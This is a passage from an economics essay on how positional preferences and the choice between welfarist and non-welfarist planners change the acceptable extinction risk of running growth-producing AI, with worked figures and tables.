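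The objection from freedom is even weaker against limits on dangerous AI. Running an AI that might kill everyone endangers other people, so a society has reason to restrict it even if α is zero. Status concerns affect only how much growth the society gives up by restricting it.

The other objection is that governments should discourage envy, not reward it. Frank and Sunstein leave open whether reducing envy is a proper aim of policy. They concede that rewarding it could discourage production and encourage more envy, some of it strategic, though envy may also make people work harder. Their main reply is that much of the harm from falling behind has nothing to do with envy. People judge what they have against what others consume, just as a 60°F day feels warmer to someone in Helsinki in February than to someone in Havana in November. A slight overbite would hardly have embarrassed a teenager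 in eighteenth-century Scotland, where not even the rich wore braces, but it earned a girl from a poor family in 1990s Illinois the nickname Rabbit.

Having less than other people does some harm beyond hurt feelings. A computer from 1995 puts its owner at a disadvantage once everyone else has one from 2005. Low pay may also lead employers and acquaintances to underestimate a person's ability.

This reply works for part of α, but nobody knows how large a part. Surveys in which people choose between societies with different incomes can't separate resentment of richer neighbours from fear of being priced out of a good school district. A planner who wants to exclude only envy would therefore have to guess how much of α to remove.

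### Planners who respect status concerns and planners who don't

Economists call a planner welfarist if the planner counts everything people care about, including relative consumption. A non-welfarist planner overrides some of people's preferences. Aronsson, Ghosh and Wendner (2021), in *Positional Preferences and Efficiency in a Dynamic Economy*, compare the two planners in a model of economic growth. Their non-welfarist planner gives no value to changes in relative consumption or wealth, but respects everything else people want.

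If people are identical and compare themselves only with others in the same country, both planners make the same choices, because the welfarist sees that everyone's attempts to get ahead cancel out and the non-welfarist gives getting ahead no value. With α = 0.4, both would value an extra dollar for everyone at 60% of its private value. Aronsson and Johansson-Stenman (2014), in *Paternalism against Veblen*, found a similar result for income tax. If everyone compares themselves with the average and is equally positional, the two kinds of government can use the same formulas for marginal tax rates to reach their preferred outcomes.

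Welfarist and non-welfarist planners disagree when people compare themselves with foreigners. A welfarist national government counts its citizens' gain in standing when they overtake another country, and ignores the foreigners' loss. Aronsson and colleagues find that competing non-welfarist governments may reach the best outcome for the world, but welfarist ones typically don't.

Their model has no extinction risk, but adding foreign comparisons to Jones's model produces a similar contrast. With α at 0.4 and half of all comparisons made with foreigners, a welfarist government acting alone values a life-year at 7.5, as before. If only its country gets the growth from AI, it runs the AI for 25 years at a 1% annual risk of extinction, accepting a total risk of 22%. A non-welfarist government, which gives status no weight, values a life-year at 10 and never runs the AI, so it is the more cautious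 of the two in a race between countries.

### Two ways to ignore status

"Ignoring status" is ambiguous, because the ratio form can be written in two ways:

ū + (1 − α) log c + α log(c/C) = ū + log c − α log C.

A planner who thinks status shouldn't count might delete α log(c/C), the value of being ahead, which leaves ū + (1 − α) log c. When everyone consumes the same amount, that term is zero, so deleting it changes nothing. With α = 0.4, growth is still worth 0.6, a life-year is still worth 10 years of consumption, and the planner never starts the AI. Aronsson and colleagues' non-welfarist planner ignores status in this way.

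Another planner might delete the term −α log C, which represents the harm from other people's consumption. This leaves ū + log c, Jones's original function. Growth regains its full value, a life-year is worth 6, and a one-in-three risk of extinction is acceptable again.

In the difference form, the equivalent of deleting the harm is to fix the consumption that people compare themselves with at today's level. The planner still values a life-year at 6 today, but runs the AI for only 11 years and accepts an 11% risk. Once people consume several times the fixed benchmark, comparison adds little to the value of consuming more.

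A decision-maker might leave out the value people place on being ahead of others if, like Harsanyi, they want to exclude hostile feelings, and if they also think that pride in outranking others deserves no more weight than envy. On this view, growth is valuable only for the benefit people get from their own consumption, regardless of how much others consume.

Deleting the harm fits Dworkin's distinction better. The planner counts people's wish for a larger house in full, whatever their reasons, and ignores their neighbours' wish that they not have it. This is attractive because the planner doesn't need to inspect anyone's motives for wanting a house. But the planner also credits each person with the pleasure of getting ahead even when everyone's consumption rises together and no one gets ahead. With α = 0.4, that pleasure makes up 40% of the value the planner assigns to growth.

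Deleting all of α also removes losses that have nothing to do with envy, such as the outdated computer. If half of α were envy and the planner deleted only that half, growth would be worth 0.8 and a life-year 7.5. The planner would then run the AI for 25 years, with a 22% risk.

The planners also differ when only some people get richer. The table shows the average change in welfare with α = 0.4 in the ratio form, leaving out extinction risk.

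| What the planner counts | Everyone's consumption doubles | Half the people's consumption doubles | 1% of people get 100 times richer |
|---|---|---|---|
| All preferences | 0.42 | 0.18 | −0.23 |
| All except the value of being ahead | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.03 |
| All except the harm from others' consumption | 0.69 | 0.35 | 0.05 |

In the last column, the planner who counts all preferences would reject the growth even if it were perfectly safe. The objection to counting envy is most persuasive here, because 99% of people would be preventing a gain that takes no goods from them. The figure of −0.23 also assumes that people compare themselves with an average that a few very rich people have doubled. The loss would be much smaller if they compared themselves mainly with their neighbours.

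### When everyone would refuse the gamble

Economists have a general argument against overriding preferences. Kaplow and Shavell (2004) restate their 2001 proof in *Any Non-welfarist Method of Policy Assessment Violates the Pareto Principle*. The Pareto principle holds that one outcome is better than another if everyone prefers it.

The proof starts with a planner who prefers outcome A to outcome B although everyone is equally well off in both. If everyone in B then gets a tiny amount more of some good, everyone prefers B. But the planner still prefers A if the planner's judgments change only gradually with the amount of the good.

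In Jones's gamble, for example, with α = 0.4, a planner who ignores the harm people suffer from others' consumption runs the AI for 40 years. By people's own standards, this replaces a guaranteed welfare of 6 with a 67% chance of 8.4, which is worth only 5.6. The planner would therefore take a gamble on people's behalf that every one of them would refuse.

Chang gives the Pareto principle priority and excludes objectionable preferences only when people disagree. He accepts that this rule breaks some conditions theorists often impose. Applied to AI, the rule would forbid the planner from taking a gamble that everyone rejects, but would let the planner disregard envy when growth benefits some people more than others. I find no better compromise in this debate, though it requires the planner to separate envy from other effects of comparison.

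### Whose lives count

A planner must also decide whether to count people who are not yet born. Extinction would deprive them of their whole lives, while growth would only improve those lives. Even so, in Jones's simple model, counting them does not change whether a gamble with extinction is acceptable. A larger or longer future raises the loss from extinction and the gain from growth in the same proportion, because more people would enjoy the extra consumption.

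This works only because AI makes every later generation richer than it would have been without it. Suppose instead that AI would raise consumption tenfold at once, that ordinary growth of 2% a year would do the same in 115 years, and that consumption would stay constant after reaching that level either way. People born after those 115 years would gain nothing from the AI, but extinction would still prevent them from ever living. The table gives the highest acceptable risk of extinction with logarithmic utility, a constant population and no discounting.

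| Who gains from the AI | Years counted | α = 0 | α = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every generation | Any number | 28% | 19% |
| Only people before ordinary growth catches up | 100 | 16% | 11% |
| Only people before ordinary growth catches up | 1,000 | 1.6% | 1.1% |
| Only people before ordinary growth catches up | 10,000 | 0.16% | 0.11% |

Status concerns lower the acceptable risk by about a third in every row. Counting 10,000 years instead of 100 lowers it by a factor of about 100.

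Jones's richer model has a milder version of this effect. If γ = 2 and the AI doesn't reduce mortality, reducing the effective discount rate from 2% to 0.55% a year lowers the acceptable risk for infinite consumption from 7.1% to 3.1%. The acceptable risk falls because ordinary growth would bring later generations close to the ceiling on welfare anyway. Without ordinary growth, the discount rate would make no difference. The lower social discount rate that Johansson-Stenman and Sterner found applies to future consumption, so it is no reason to change the weight given to future lives.

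The best argument for counting future people is that a good life is worth as much to the person who lives it in 2300 as in 2026. The best objection is that no one suffers from never being born, and few people think a couple has a duty to have a child merely because the child would be happy. If a planner accepts this objection and counts only people alive today on both sides, and those people enjoy the gain for the rest of their lives, the number of people again cancels and the answer is the same as in the top row of the table.

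Some people think we should make life better for whoever will exist, but that it isn't bad if no one does. A planner with this mixed view counts future people's gains from growth but not the loss of their lives, which makes the gamble far more attractive. If people alive today have a tenth of all present and future welfare, the acceptable risk for a permanent tenfold rise in consumption is 79% with α = 0 and 70% with α = 0.4. The mixed view matches the way many people think about having children, but it leads to a strange result here. The planner would accept a 79% risk that future people never live, mostly to make them richer, although people who valued their own lives and consumption the same way would accept at most 28% for themselves.
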